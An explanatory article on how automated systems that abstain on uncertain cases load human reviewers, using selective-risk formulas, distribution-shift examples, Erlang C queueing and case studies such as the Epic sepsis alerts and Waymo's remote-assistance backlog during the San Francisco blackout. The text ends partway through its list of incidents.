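# Human reviewer capacity and alert fatigue when automated systems abstain more often

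## How automated systems hand uncertain cases to people

In selective prediction, an automated system decides only the cases it is likely to get right and passes the rest on, usually to a human reviewer. A diagnostic model can pass an unclear scan to a radiologist, and a lending model can pass a borderline application to an analyst. Researchers also call this prediction with a reject option, or learning with abstention. It works only as well as the reviewers do. If the incoming cases change, the system may abstain far more often while the number of reviewers stays the same. When that happens, reviewers fall behind, rush, or sign off on cases without really examining them.

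For each case, a model produces a provisional decision and a score for how far to trust it. The system issues the decision if the score is at or above a fixed threshold, and otherwise abstains, meaning it withholds the decision. Passing an abstained case to a person is a separate step called deferral. Rabanser, in the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), notes that the case could instead go to a more powerful model or wait for more data.

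The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of cases that a model may not handle reliably, ambiguous and novel. A case is ambiguous when the recorded information fits more than one answer, or when the type of model used can't capture the pattern, and more training data may not fix either problem. A case is novel when it differs too much from everything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor broke or because conditions have changed since the data was collected. An ordinary classifier's confidence measures only ambiguity, so a system that should also catch novel cases needs to measure how far each case is from the training data. Both scores mainly need to rank cases correctly, with the likely errors at the bottom, and don't have to be accurate probabilities.

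*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much work a conservation project can save by sending people only uncertain cases. The project used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, where roughly seven images in ten contain no animal. A group of models scored each photograph between 0 (empty) and 1 (animal), and the system deferred on one band of scores where a person was more likely than the models to be right. The researchers set the band so that about 1% of photographs went to a person, which is about 50 from a memory card of 5,000, or 1,000 a month. They estimated that this would take at most three hours of human work a month, compared with 302 hours for reviewing every photograph.

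### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself. It equals one minus the abstention rate, so at 90% coverage, to borrow an example from Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, about one case in ten goes to a person. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases the system decides. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives compact formulas for both:

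coverage = P( s(X) = 1 )

selective risk = E( ℓ(f(X), Y) | s(X) = 1 )

Here X is a case, f(X) is the system's decision on it, and Y is the right answer. The function s(X) equals 1 when the system decides and 0 when it abstains. For a right-or-wrong decision, the loss ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. On a test set, coverage is then the share of all cases that the system decides, and selective risk is the share of decided cases that it gets wrong. Selective risk excludes abstained cases. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, a fitting term because no reviewer sees those errors. In the Serengeti system, coverage was about 99% and selective risk was 2.2%.

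The trade between the two is easier to see in an invented example, which will also serve in later sections. A system receives 600 cases an hour. If it decided them all it would get 24 wrong, or 4%. Raising the threshold changes the figures like this:

| Threshold | Coverage | Cases for reviewers, per hour | Errors among decided cases, per hour | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0 | 24 | 4.0% |
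| 0.70 | 98% | 12 | 19 | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 95% | 30 | 14 | 2.5% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 60 | 9 | 1.7% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 120 | 5 | 1.0% |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of coverage and selective risk that a chosen threshold produces. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on abstention in scientific reasoning, varies the threshold across its whole range and plots the resulting points as a risk-coverage curve. In the example, the number of reviews needed to remove each error from the automated stream rises quickly. Sending the first 12 cases an hour to reviewers removes five errors. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removes another five but sends 30 more cases to reviewers, and the last step removes four errors for 60 more cases. These errors are corrected only if the reviewers get the cases right.

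The example system runs at a threshold of 0.80, so it abstains on 5% of cases and sends 30 an hour to reviewers. A proper examination takes ten minutes, so the six reviewers on duty have a combined review capacity of 36 cases an hour. Utilisation, the rate at which cases arrive for review divided by review capacity, is 30/36, or about 83%. Of the 30 withheld decisions, ten would have been wrong. A reviewer who approved every provisional decision unread would therefore still be right two times in three, which makes careless review hard to spot.

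A common way to set a threshold such as 0.80, and the one Pesenti and colleagues use, is to run the model on held-out cases and choose the value that gives the desired coverage. The 95% coverage is therefore a forecast for future cases. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that the evaluation of such systems assumes that the test cases represent those the system will receive in use, but the threshold does not ensure this.

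### From the reject option to learning to defer

C. K. Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) is the usual starting point for the field, although some writers go back to a 1957 paper by Chow. The 1970 paper describes the best rejection rule for a pattern-recognition system, which is to decide only when the most probable answer is probable enough. It also describes a general relation between error and rejection rates. In the version of the rule that Rabanser presents, each rejection carries a fixed penalty, regardless of who handles the case afterwards or how well.

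*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) dropped the fixed penalty for abstaining and introduced learning to defer, which trains the model to reduce the errors of the whole pipeline, including those of the person who receives the deferred cases. In the paper's example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under a plain reject option it should pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the pipeline does better when the model decides. The paper proves that the reject option is the special case in which the second decision-maker has the same loss on every case. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag introduced what *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) calls the first consistent surrogate loss for the problem. Minimizing this training objective also gives the best deferral rule, which is to defer when the person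 is at least as likely to be right as the model.

### Abstentions, alerts and requests for confirmation

Much of what researchers know about overloaded reviewers comes from people handling work other than abstentions, so the differences between the situations matter.

When a system abstains, the case has no decision until a person makes one. An alert draws attention to a possible problem, such as a falling heart rate or a network break-in, but events continue whether or not anyone responds. A request for confirmation comes with a decision that the person only has to accept or reject. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine people and models, makes a similar distinction. In what it calls human overseeing, the machine and the person act in sequence on the same case, whereas in learning to abstain only one of them acts.

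Coding agents, which write and run software for developers, have made confirmation requests very common. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies runtime permission requests, in which an agent asks a developer whether it may run a command, change a file or reach an outside resource. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval of commands and file changes by default (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Anthropic has since made an automatic mode the default on several plans. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, most of which were probably for safe, routine commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

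Findings about volume should carry over from one kind of message to another, because a person with twice as many items has half as long for each, whatever the items are. Habituation, the fading of attention to something that keeps recurring, probably carries over as well. Salerno and colleagues draw on studies of browser warnings and phone permissions when they discuss coding agents, and they caution tool-makers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may reflect fatigue.

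A clinician can dismiss an alert and carry on working, so a study of alerts can count dismissals and missed responses. Reviewers can't dismiss an abstained case in the same way, because somebody still has to enter a decision. The equivalent failure is entering a decision without looking at the case, which the records don't distinguish from any other decision.

People may learn to disregard alerts because most turn out not to matter, and something similar may happen with permission prompts that are nearly always harmless. Abstained cases differ because they are the ones the model is more likely to get wrong. In the Serengeti data, the models were right on only 57.7% of the photographs they deferred, compared with 97.8% of the rest. A reviewer who knows this has less reason to approve cases without checking them, but also has a harder job and may tire sooner. Alert studies cannot show which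 effect is larger, so figures from hospital wards or security desks are better evidence for the direction of an effect on reviewers of abstained cases than for its size.

The design of the reviewer's screen can blur the distinction between abstaining and asking for confirmation. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, notes that a system can keep a withheld prediction as a low-confidence candidate for an expert to handle instead of deleting it. If that candidate appears next to an "approve" button, the abstention becomes a request for confirmation for the reviewer, and evidence on how readily people follow automated suggestions applies much more directly.

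### The reviewer that evaluations assume

Learning to defer brought the reviewer into the calculation, but only as a fixed quantity. The standard objective, as Mou and colleagues set it out, is the average over all cases of

(1 − r) · 1(h ≠ y) + r · 1(m ≠ y)

where r is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it decides, h is the system's decision, m the reviewer's, y the right answer, and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The formula has no term for how many other cases reached the reviewer that hour, how long the case waited, or how far into a shift the reviewer was.

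Evaluations often also assume that human answers arrive at once and never get worse. Researchers take a dataset that people labelled earlier and look up the stored label whenever the system defers a case. Bondi and colleagues describe a 2020 evaluation of this type by Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, in which the labellers had not known that they were part of a human-machine team. In the running example, 300 stored labels an hour would come back as quickly as 30.

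Most evaluations therefore assume that a reviewer is always free and is as accurate on deferred cases as when working alone. The following sections test that assumption, and several research groups have already objected to parts of it. Bondi and colleagues, who tested whether people judge differently when told that the system has abstained, dispute the idea that people behave the same way in a team as they do alone. Pesenti and colleagues argue that accuracy may depend on the deferral policy, since the policy determines which cases a person sees. They imagine an airport screener whose system defers mostly scans of pointed but harmless objects. The screener learns to clear pointed objects quickly and may then miss a dangerous one.

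Newer models of deferral tend to account for either reviewer error or the cost of waiting, but not both. Mou and colleagues let the reviewer's accuracy drift over time, but their objective includes no cost for waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes one. In its model, deferred questions join a queue of limited length and each adds a cost for every round it stays there, but the experts always answer correctly. In a real review team, delays and errors are likely to increase together, because reviewers have the most reason to rush when the queue is longest.

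## Why abstention rises when the incoming cases change

The threshold in the running example stays at 0.80, but the 5% abstention rate was only a forecast from held-out cases. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to build and test a system and the cases it now receives. It can push far more scores below the threshold even if no one changes the system. Some shifts instead lower accuracy while scores stay high, so reviewers don't notice them.

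### How a small drop in scores becomes a surge

Suppose the scores in the running example follow a normal curve. Real confidence scores tend to crowd near 1, but stretching the scale until they form a bell shape keeps them in the same order, so the same cases fall below the threshold. For 5% of cases to fall below it, the threshold has to sit 1.645 standard deviations under the mean. If every score then drops by d standard deviations, the gap between the threshold and the new mean shrinks to 1.645 − d, and

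abstention rate = Φ(d − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. With 600 cases an hour and a review capacity of 36, the results are:

| Fall in mean score (standard deviations) | Abstention rate | Cases for reviewers, per hour | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 30 | 83% |
| 0.24 | 8% | 48 | 133% |
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 76 | 211% |
| 1.0 | 26% | 156 | 433% |

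A fall of only 0.09 standard deviations raises abstention to 6%, which is enough to occupy all six reviewers. With any larger fall, the queue grows for as long as the shift lasts.

The rise is steep because a normal curve gets taller towards its middle. On the original cases, 5% of scores lie below the threshold and another 7.6% lie within half a standard deviation above it, so if scores drop by half a standard deviation, abstentions more than double. The proportional increase is larger when abstention starts out rarer. The same drop raises a 20% abstention rate to about 37%, which is less than double, but raises a 1% rate to about 3.4%, which is more than triple. An organisation that staffed its review team for rare abstentions therefore faces the largest proportional increase in workload from a given shift.

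Shifts rarely move every score by the same amount. Suppose a new clinic supplies a tenth of the cases, and its scores average two standard deviations lower than the rest. The system abstains on 64% of the clinic's cases and 5% of the others, which sends reviewers 65 cases an hour in total. The overall mean score has fallen by only 0.2 standard deviations, and if every score had dropped by that much, reviewers would have received about 45. Abstention can also rise with no change in the mean. If the standard deviation of the scores grows by a quarter while the mean stays the same, 9.4% of cases fall below the threshold. Someone who monitors only the mean score would underestimate the clinic's effect and miss the wider spread.

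### Why the extra cases arrive together

If each case independently had a 5% chance of an abstention, the hourly number would stay close to 30 and would reach 48 or more in only about one hour in a thousand. After a shift of 0.24 standard deviations, 48 an hour is typical, and it stays typical until the cause goes away or somebody changes the system. A miscalibrated scanner, a redesigned application form or a new kind of fraud affects many cases on the same days, often in the same department, so reviewers can't count on quiet hours to absorb the extra work.

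Averages can hide this overload. Suppose that nineteen of twenty weeks are normal and one has the full one-standard-deviation shift. Reviewers have slack for nineteen weeks and then, for one week, more than four times the work they can do. Yet the average over the whole period is about 36 cases an hour, almost exactly what the team can review. An average taken from the normal weeks alone would be 30 and would not show the overload at all.

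Something similar happened in American hospitals in early 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, widely used software that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The arithmetic is similar to that for abstentions because the software raised an alert when a patient's score reached a fixed threshold, at most once a day per patient. In the eight weeks before each hospital's first Covid-19 case, the 24 hospitals together had between 863 and 983 alerts a day, from 9% or 10% of their patients.

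The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21% between the week starting 21 days before the first case and the week starting 21 days after it. Alerts per day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. If the share had stayed at 9%, the smaller number of patients would have produced about 620 alerts a day. Two weeks later, the actual number had reached 1,504 a day. The pattern was less uniform in smaller hospitals than in larger ones, so the pooled figures don't describe what each hospital faced.

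Wong and colleagues suggest that the higher share could reflect cancelled elective surgery and sicker remaining patients. Cancellations alone would have raised the share without adding any alerts, so the 410 extra alerts a day point to more patients with high scores. The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so its figures show that the load on staff grew but not whether the model got worse. The University of Michigan, one of the four health systems involved, paused the alerts after nurses reported getting too many.

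### Measured rises in abstention

Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, measured abstention in models that predict a number together with a range that should contain the true value. They compared two ways of deciding when to abstain. A width threshold abstains when the range is wide. A learned gate is a part of the model that is trained alongside the predictions and scores how safe each one is to release. Rubi and Katz set both methods to accept 70% of cases. Then, in each of 18 datasets, they found the input variable that best tracked the model's errors and treated the 20% of cases with the highest values of that variable as a shifted group.

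In the shifted group, abstention rose by a median of 19.3 percentage points with the learned gate and 4.6 points with the width threshold. From a starting rate of 30%, this means abstaining on roughly half of the cases with the gate and roughly a third with the threshold. Abstention rose more with the gate on 15 of the 18 datasets, and on three of them the gate abstained on between 73% and 96% of the shifted group. The method that was better at recognising problem cases therefore produced the larger increase in abstentions, which an organisation should consider if it upgrades its confidence score without increasing its review capacity.

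The experiment is a fairly undemanding test. Rubi and Katz already knew where the errors were when they chose the shifted groups, and they took those groups from the original test data rather than from data collected after conditions had changed. On two datasets, both methods abstained less in the supposedly harder group.

Language models show a larger jump. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested small models that choose from a list of options, as when software routes a customer's message to the right department. They used familiar data to set a threshold for answering, aiming to keep the error rate among answered cases below 10%. At that threshold, Qwen3-4B, the larger of their two main models, left 6.1% of familiar inputs unanswered. This rose to 38.8% across nine shifted test sets, which included new subject areas, unfamiliar requests and reworded options. At 600 cases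 an hour, deferred cases would rise from about 37 to about 233.

In engineering, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared no shift, a soft shift and a hard shift on seven datasets. One of their methods can abstain, though not through a fixed score threshold. For each new input it gives more weight to past examples that resemble it, and it abstains when those examples are too few to support a finite range. Its abstention rates were:

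| Prediction task and hard shift | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-plant output, hottest weather | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Ship's turbine wear, top speeds | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Air-quality sensor, first winter | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Jet-engine life, new fault type | 0% | 1% | 37% |
| Concrete strength, older samples | 1% | 26% | 97% |
| Building heating, more glazing | 0% | 54% | 100% |
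| Yacht resistance, higher speeds | 31% | 76% | 100% |

The average abstention rate under the hard shift was 85%. Abstaining is often correct in such cases, since a model trained only on cool days has little basis for making predictions in a heatwave. The first four rows are the most worrying for planning, because the soft shift caused almost no abstentions there. A team that had come through a mild change without extra work could have wrongly concluded that a severe one would be just as manageable.

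Abstention can be unexpectedly high even when the incoming cases haven't changed. The yacht model abstained on 31% of cases without any shift because it had so few past examples to compare them with. On a set of 200 hand X-rays, a threshold that Rubi and Katz had set to accept 90% of cases accepted only 68%. They attribute the shortfall to the small sample, and on a much larger set of photographs the acceptance rate matched the target almost exactly. A new system with a small test set can therefore overwhelm its reviewers on the first day, before the incoming cases change.

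### When the system stays confident

A model can also be overconfident when inputs change and abstain too rarely. Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, so every possible answer was wrong. The threshold that had left 38.8% of the other shifted inputs unanswered left only 10.5% of these unanswered on average, with large differences between training runs. Nearly 90% of these inputs would have received a wrong answer that no one reviewed.

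A stricter threshold does not always help. When the smaller model in the same study, Qwen3-0.6B, sorted banking queries and financial tweets, 30% to 60% of its most confident 5% of answers were wrong. An operator could send the other 95% of cases to people and still have an unreliable system. The remaining automated decisions can also be unsafe after a surge in abstentions. With the larger model and the same threshold, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 6 of 27 tests on shifted data, even though the model abstained more often.

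*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, by Rabanser and Papernot (2025), measures how far real systems fall short of an ideal one that always gives its wrong answers the lowest scores. At coverage c, an ideal system whose overall accuracy is a would be right on a share of its decided cases equal to

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

In the running example, overall accuracy is 96% and coverage is 95%. An ideal ranking would place all 24 hourly errors among the 30 abstentions, for a selective risk of zero. The actual system leaves 14 errors in the automated stream, for a selective risk of 2.5%, so its gap from the ideal is 2.5 percentage points.

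Rabanser and Papernot tracked this gap on artificial data that they stretched, rotated and moved, on photographs with increasingly severe corruption, and on cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. The gap widened as the shifts became stronger. Part of the widening may reflect a larger number of errors, which can widen the gap even if the scores rank cases as well as before, but the researchers note that shifts typically make the ranking worse too. They describe the resulting classifiers as "over-confidently wrong". Their comparison shows that a system's decisions on the cases it keeps become less trustworthy at any given level of coverage. Because it holds coverage constant, it doesn't show how many abstentions a fixed threshold would have produced.

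Some scores cannot respond to a shift because of how the model computes them. Many popular models for tabular data consist of decision trees, which make the same prediction for every input beyond the training range as for the last range they learned. Lawal and colleagues trained such models on buildings with glazing of up to 25% and tested them at 40%. Two of the models still predicted the heating load they had learned for 25%, about 22.8 kWh per square metre, when the true average was 25.4. The uncertainty range did not change either. Three tree-based methods whose ranges should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 2% of the time, and a threshold on the width of the range would not have triggered abstention.

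Other scores measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) distinguishes between uncertainty caused by missing data, such as a film with few ratings, and uncertainty caused by a changed context, such as viewers whose tastes have changed. A score based on the number of past ratings works well for the first problem. But when Doku trained on older film ratings and tested on newer ones, abstaining by that score was no more reliable than abstaining at random. A film can have thousands of ratings that are now a poor guide to what people like. Scores based on recent activity, or on disagreement between several models, did better but did not fully solve the problem.

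A low number of cases sent to reviewers therefore doesn't show that the system is accurate. In the study by Lawal and colleagues, eleven methods always gave an answer, and under hard shift their 95% ranges contained the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average. For the air-quality sensor, the problem appeared when the season changed. One method's ranges contained the true value only 69% to 74% of the time in each month from December to March, and tests on the preceding months had shown no sign of the problem.

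Correcting an overconfident system can also cause a surge in deferred cases. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied a system that sorts user requests and receives a growing share of requests outside its remit. When these made up 30% of the traffic, the unchanged system's precision fell to 75.3%. Adjusting it for the new traffic restored precision to 93.5% but cut coverage to 45.5%. In the running example, that would mean 327 deferred cases an hour, starting on the day of the correction. Waiting for monitoring to detect the change is risky too. If the right answers have changed but the inputs look the same, monitoring may show little without fresh labels. A monitor with 2,000 probes detected only 11.3% of a small shift of this type.

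### Which cases the reviewers receive

The additional cases on which the system abstains may be harder than the usual ones, or they may be unfamiliar cases that it would have decided correctly. Real shifts often bring both kinds. For example, a blurred scan is harder for everyone to read, but a sharp scan from a new machine may look unlike the training images and still be easy to read.

*SIFT* (2026) describes a detector that checks the written reasoning of language models. The detector abstained on 51% of cases, and disproportionately on long reasoning, on changes of language or model, and on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. The paper notes that the cases the detector did decide were therefore easier than average. The cases left for reviewers are harder than average, so a reviewer's accuracy on a random sample of all cases would overstate their accuracy on the queue.

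How the system decides to abstain affects the mix of cases sent to reviewers. A score for distance from the training data flags unfamiliar cases, whether or not their unfamiliarity causes errors. In tests by Saeed and colleagues, distance alone ranked errors barely better than chance. Some unfamiliar requests were easy, and the model gave confident wrong answers to some ordinary-looking knowledge questions. The researchers therefore left distance out of their risk score and used it only to choose which threshold to apply.

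Width thresholds also send people many cases whose range was right, because wide ranges were less likely than narrow ones to miss the true value, as Rubi and Katz found. With about 70% of cases accepted, the range missed the true value in 11.3% of accepted cases under the width threshold, compared with 5.4% under the learned gate. The width threshold was good at catching large errors in the single best estimate, so whether those reviews are wasted depends on whether people rely on the range or the estimate.

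How much a reviewer's effort achieves depends on what proportion of the extra cases the system decided wrongly. In a normal hour of the running example, 10 of the 30 provisional decisions sent for review are wrong. Suppose a change in the incoming cases raises the number deferred to 76 an hour. If all 46 extra cases are unfamiliar but correctly decided, only 13% of the provisional decisions are wrong, and a reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 87% of the time, up from 67%. Careful reading would seldom change an outcome, and attention may fade. If the system decided half of the extra cases wrongly, 43% of the provisional decisions are wrong, and approving everything would let through 33 errors an hour instead of 10.

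Harder cases also take longer. If each of the 46 needs fifteen minutes instead of ten, the six reviewers can examine only about 28 cases of this mix an hour, down from 36, while arrivals have more than doubled. The team can't tell from the length of the queue which situation it is in. The share of provisional decisions that reviewers overturn is a better guide, but only while they have time to examine the cases properly.

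## How the review queue fills up

The review team in the running example can handle 36 cases an hour and normally receives 30. Even with this spare capacity, more than half of the cases have to wait for a free reviewer, and a few more cases an hour can make the average wait several times longer. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why. Call centres have long used it to decide how many people to put on a shift, and the same formulas apply to a queue of abstained cases, with some caveats.

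### Arrival rate, service rate and Little's law

The arrival rate, λ, is the number of cases that reach the reviewers per hour. The service rate, μ, is the number that one reviewer can examine properly per hour. With N reviewers on duty, review capacity is Nμ and utilisation is

ρ = λ / (Nμ)

In the example, λ is 30, μ is 6 and N is 6, which gives the 83% from earlier. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum's 2003 review of call-centre research also defines the offered load, R = λ/μ, which measures the incoming work in full-time people. Here R is 5. Five reviewers could just keep up if a case arrived exactly every two minutes and always took ten minutes to review. Real cases come in bunches and vary in length, so the team needs the sixth reviewer to keep the queue from growing.

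Little's law links the length of a queue to the time spent in it:

L = λW

L is the average number of cases waiting and W is the average wait. The textbook chapter *Some Important Relationships in Queueing Theory* derives Little's law by adding up the time that all users spend in the system over a long period. Dividing that total by the length of the period gives L, and dividing it by the number of arrivals gives W, so L equals W multiplied by the arrival rate. The order of service doesn't affect this result. *Little's Law* illustrates this with a wine cellar whose owner may pick any bottle, not just the oldest.

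A manager can use Little's law to estimate waits without timing any cases. If 30 cases arrive an hour and 10 are waiting on average, the average wait is 10/30 of an hour, or 20 minutes. The law assumes a steady state, in which the queue varies in length but has no lasting trend. While a queue is growing, the same calculation can badly understate how long the newest cases will wait.

### Waits near full utilisation

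To predict the wait from staffing alone, call centres commonly use a model called Erlang C. Its first step is to find the probability C that an arriving case finds every reviewer busy:

A = (R^N / N!) × 1 / (1 − ρ)

C = A / (1 + R + R²/2! + … + R^(N−1)/(N−1)! + A)

The terms before the last A in the second formula are the relative weights of having 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N − 1 reviewers busy, and A is the weight of having all of them busy. The mean wait, averaged over all cases including those that don't wait, is then

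mean wait = C / (Nμ − λ)

The bottom of this fraction is the team's spare capacity per hour. With 30 arrivals, A is 130.2 and the other terms add up to 91.4, so C is 0.59. Dividing by the six spare cases an hour gives 0.098 hours, or 5.9 minutes. By Little's law, about three cases are waiting on average while reviewers examine another five. The same formulas give these results for other arrival rates:

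| Cases for reviewers, per hour | Utilisation | Share of cases that wait | Mean wait | Share waiting over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 67% | 28% | 1.4 minutes | under 0.1% |
| 30 | 83% | 59% | 5.9 minutes | 3% |
| 34 | 94% | 85% | 25.5 minutes | 31% |
| 35 | 97% | 92% | 55 minutes | 56% |

When arrivals rise from 30 to 34 cases an hour, the mean wait more than quadruples, mostly because spare capacity falls from six cases an hour to two. The abstention rate only has to rise from 5% to 5.7% for this to happen. In the previous section's normal-curve model, a drop in scores of about 0.06 standard deviations is enough to cause that increase, and few people monitoring the scores would notice a drop that small.

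Data from real call centres show a similar curve. Gans and colleagues reproduce a plot of average wait against the share of time staff were busy, covering 3,867 hourly intervals at a fairly small call centre in 1999. Individual hours are widely scattered, but averaging neighbouring points shows waits rising much as the formula predicts.

Larger teams have shorter delays when cases happen to arrive close together. If both the team and its workload were ten times larger, with 60 reviewers and 300 cases an hour, utilisation would still be 83%, but the mean wait would fall to about seven seconds because one of the many reviewers is usually about to finish. A large organisation may therefore keep its reviewers busy nearly all the time with almost no delay, until something raises all its arrivals at once.

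### What the formula assumes

Erlang C assumes that cases arrive independently and at a constant average rate. It also assumes that handling times are independent and follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones. Reviewers are assumed to take cases in order, and no case leaves the queue before review or joins it twice. According to Gans and colleagues, planners usually apply the formula to each half-hour or hour separately and assume that the queue settles quickly within that period.

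The assumption about handling times is often good enough. *Coping with Time-Varying Demand When Setting Staffing Requirements for a Service System* (Green, Kolesar and Whitt, 2006) cites studies in which call lengths followed a different curve than assumed but varied by a similar amount. But a distribution shift breaks the assumptions about arrivals, because the average rate jumps and the extra cases share a cause. Handling times may rise at the same time.

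When cases arrive in bunches, waits are longer even if the average number of cases per hour stays the same. A standard approximation multiplies the Erlang C wait by (a + s)/2, where a measures how much the gaps between arrivals vary and s measures how much handling times vary. Both equal 1 under Erlang C's assumptions. If a scanner sends its uncertain images in batches and a rises to 3, the mean wait at 30 cases an hour doubles to about 12 minutes.

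When some callers to a call centre hang up, the wait gets shorter for everyone else. Green and colleagues note that even a few such departures can significantly change the queueing system's performance. A review queue may lack this relief. A loan application on which the automated system abstains, for example, stays in the queue until somebody decides it or a rule removes it.

For short spells of high demand, however, the formula overestimates the queue. At 34 cases an hour, the queue takes more than a day to reach its long-run average, so one busy hour at that rate does little harm. Above 36 an hour, the formula does not apply because the queue has no steady state.

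### Backlog and recovery

Suppose abstention rises to 8%, so that 48 cases an hour reach the six reviewers. They finish 36 an hour, so the queue grows by 12 an hour. After five hours it holds 60 cases, and a case that arrives then will wait an hour and 40 minutes. If arrivals then return to 30 an hour, the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only six cases an hour, so it takes another ten hours to clear, fifteen hours after it began.

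During those fifteen hours, 540 cases arrive and wait 50 minutes on average. More than half, 300, arrive after the surge has ended. Someone watching only the current abstention rate would see a normal 5% throughout the recovery, while new cases were still joining a long queue.

This calculation treats cases as a steady flow and ignores random variation, an approach that queueing theorists call a fluid model. Green and colleagues recommend such models for systems that are overloaded for a long time. The calculation also assumes that reviewers keep taking ten minutes per case, although in practice they may hurry. The general rule is:

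recovery time = length of surge × (surge arrivals − capacity) / (capacity − normal arrivals)

Recovery time depends as much on the slack in normal hours as on the size of the surge. This team would clear the same 60-case backlog in five hours if it normally received 24 cases an hour, but it would need 30 hours if it normally received 34, and another surge might well come before it finished. Making a team larger doesn't help if its workload grows in proportion. Sixty reviewers facing 480 cases an hour would build up a backlog of 600 in five hours and would also need ten hours to clear it.

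Planning for average demand can underestimate delays. Suppose that half of all weeks bring 26 cases an hour and the other half bring 34. The average is still 30 and average utilisation is still 83%, but the mean wait is roughly 15 minutes instead of six. The busy weeks add far more delay than the quiet weeks remove, and reviewers can't use quiet periods to examine cases that haven't arrived yet. Green and colleagues warn that staffing to the average arrival rate over a whole day is usually inappropriate for the same reason.

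The earlier example of nineteen normal weeks and one bad one is more extreme. The bad week brings 156 cases an hour, which is 120 more than the team can review, while a normal week leaves room for only six extra cases an hour. The team therefore needs twenty normal weeks to clear the backlog from one bad week. If a bad week follows every nineteen normal weeks, the team never catches up. Hiring is a slow remedy, since Gans and colleagues say that recruiting and training call-centre staff takes two or three months, and sometimes much longer.

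### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. A car sometimes also sends a request to a remote assistance agent, a person in a distant support centre, to confirm that it may cross. The car already has a provisional decision, but it waits at the junction until somebody answers, so the effect on other traffic is the same as an abstention.

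Three days later, Waymo wrote in the blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests had created a backlog and delayed the responses. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. It was now revising them to suit the size of its fleet.

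At a conference held by its state regulator on January 9, Waymo claimed confidentiality for its data on stalled cars, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed in a filing to the same regulator that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

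Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with causes other than dark signals, such as congestion or erratic drivers. The total also counts stops rather than cars, and many of the 829 vehicles must have stopped more than once. A summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, incorrectly refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

Waymo says that some traffic signals were out from noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. One would expect such a sudden change when requests exceed capacity, because a large team answers almost immediately until it has no spare capacity. Waymo has not published the number of requests or the waiting times, so outsiders cannot check how far requests exceeded capacity.

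The city gave its account two weeks after the company did, in the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also cover the fire, police and emergency management departments. The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 included reports of blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

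Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders between about 3 and 8 p.m., totaling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline was a second queue, and it backed up on the same evening as the first for much the same reason. The dispatchers were also busier than usual, because the emergency line received 3,978 calls that day, over 40% more than average. SFMTA says the large majority of those calls had nothing to do with driverless cars.

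Three incidents affected the fire department directly:

- At 2:20 p.m., the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and they had to move it to make room for other crews.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
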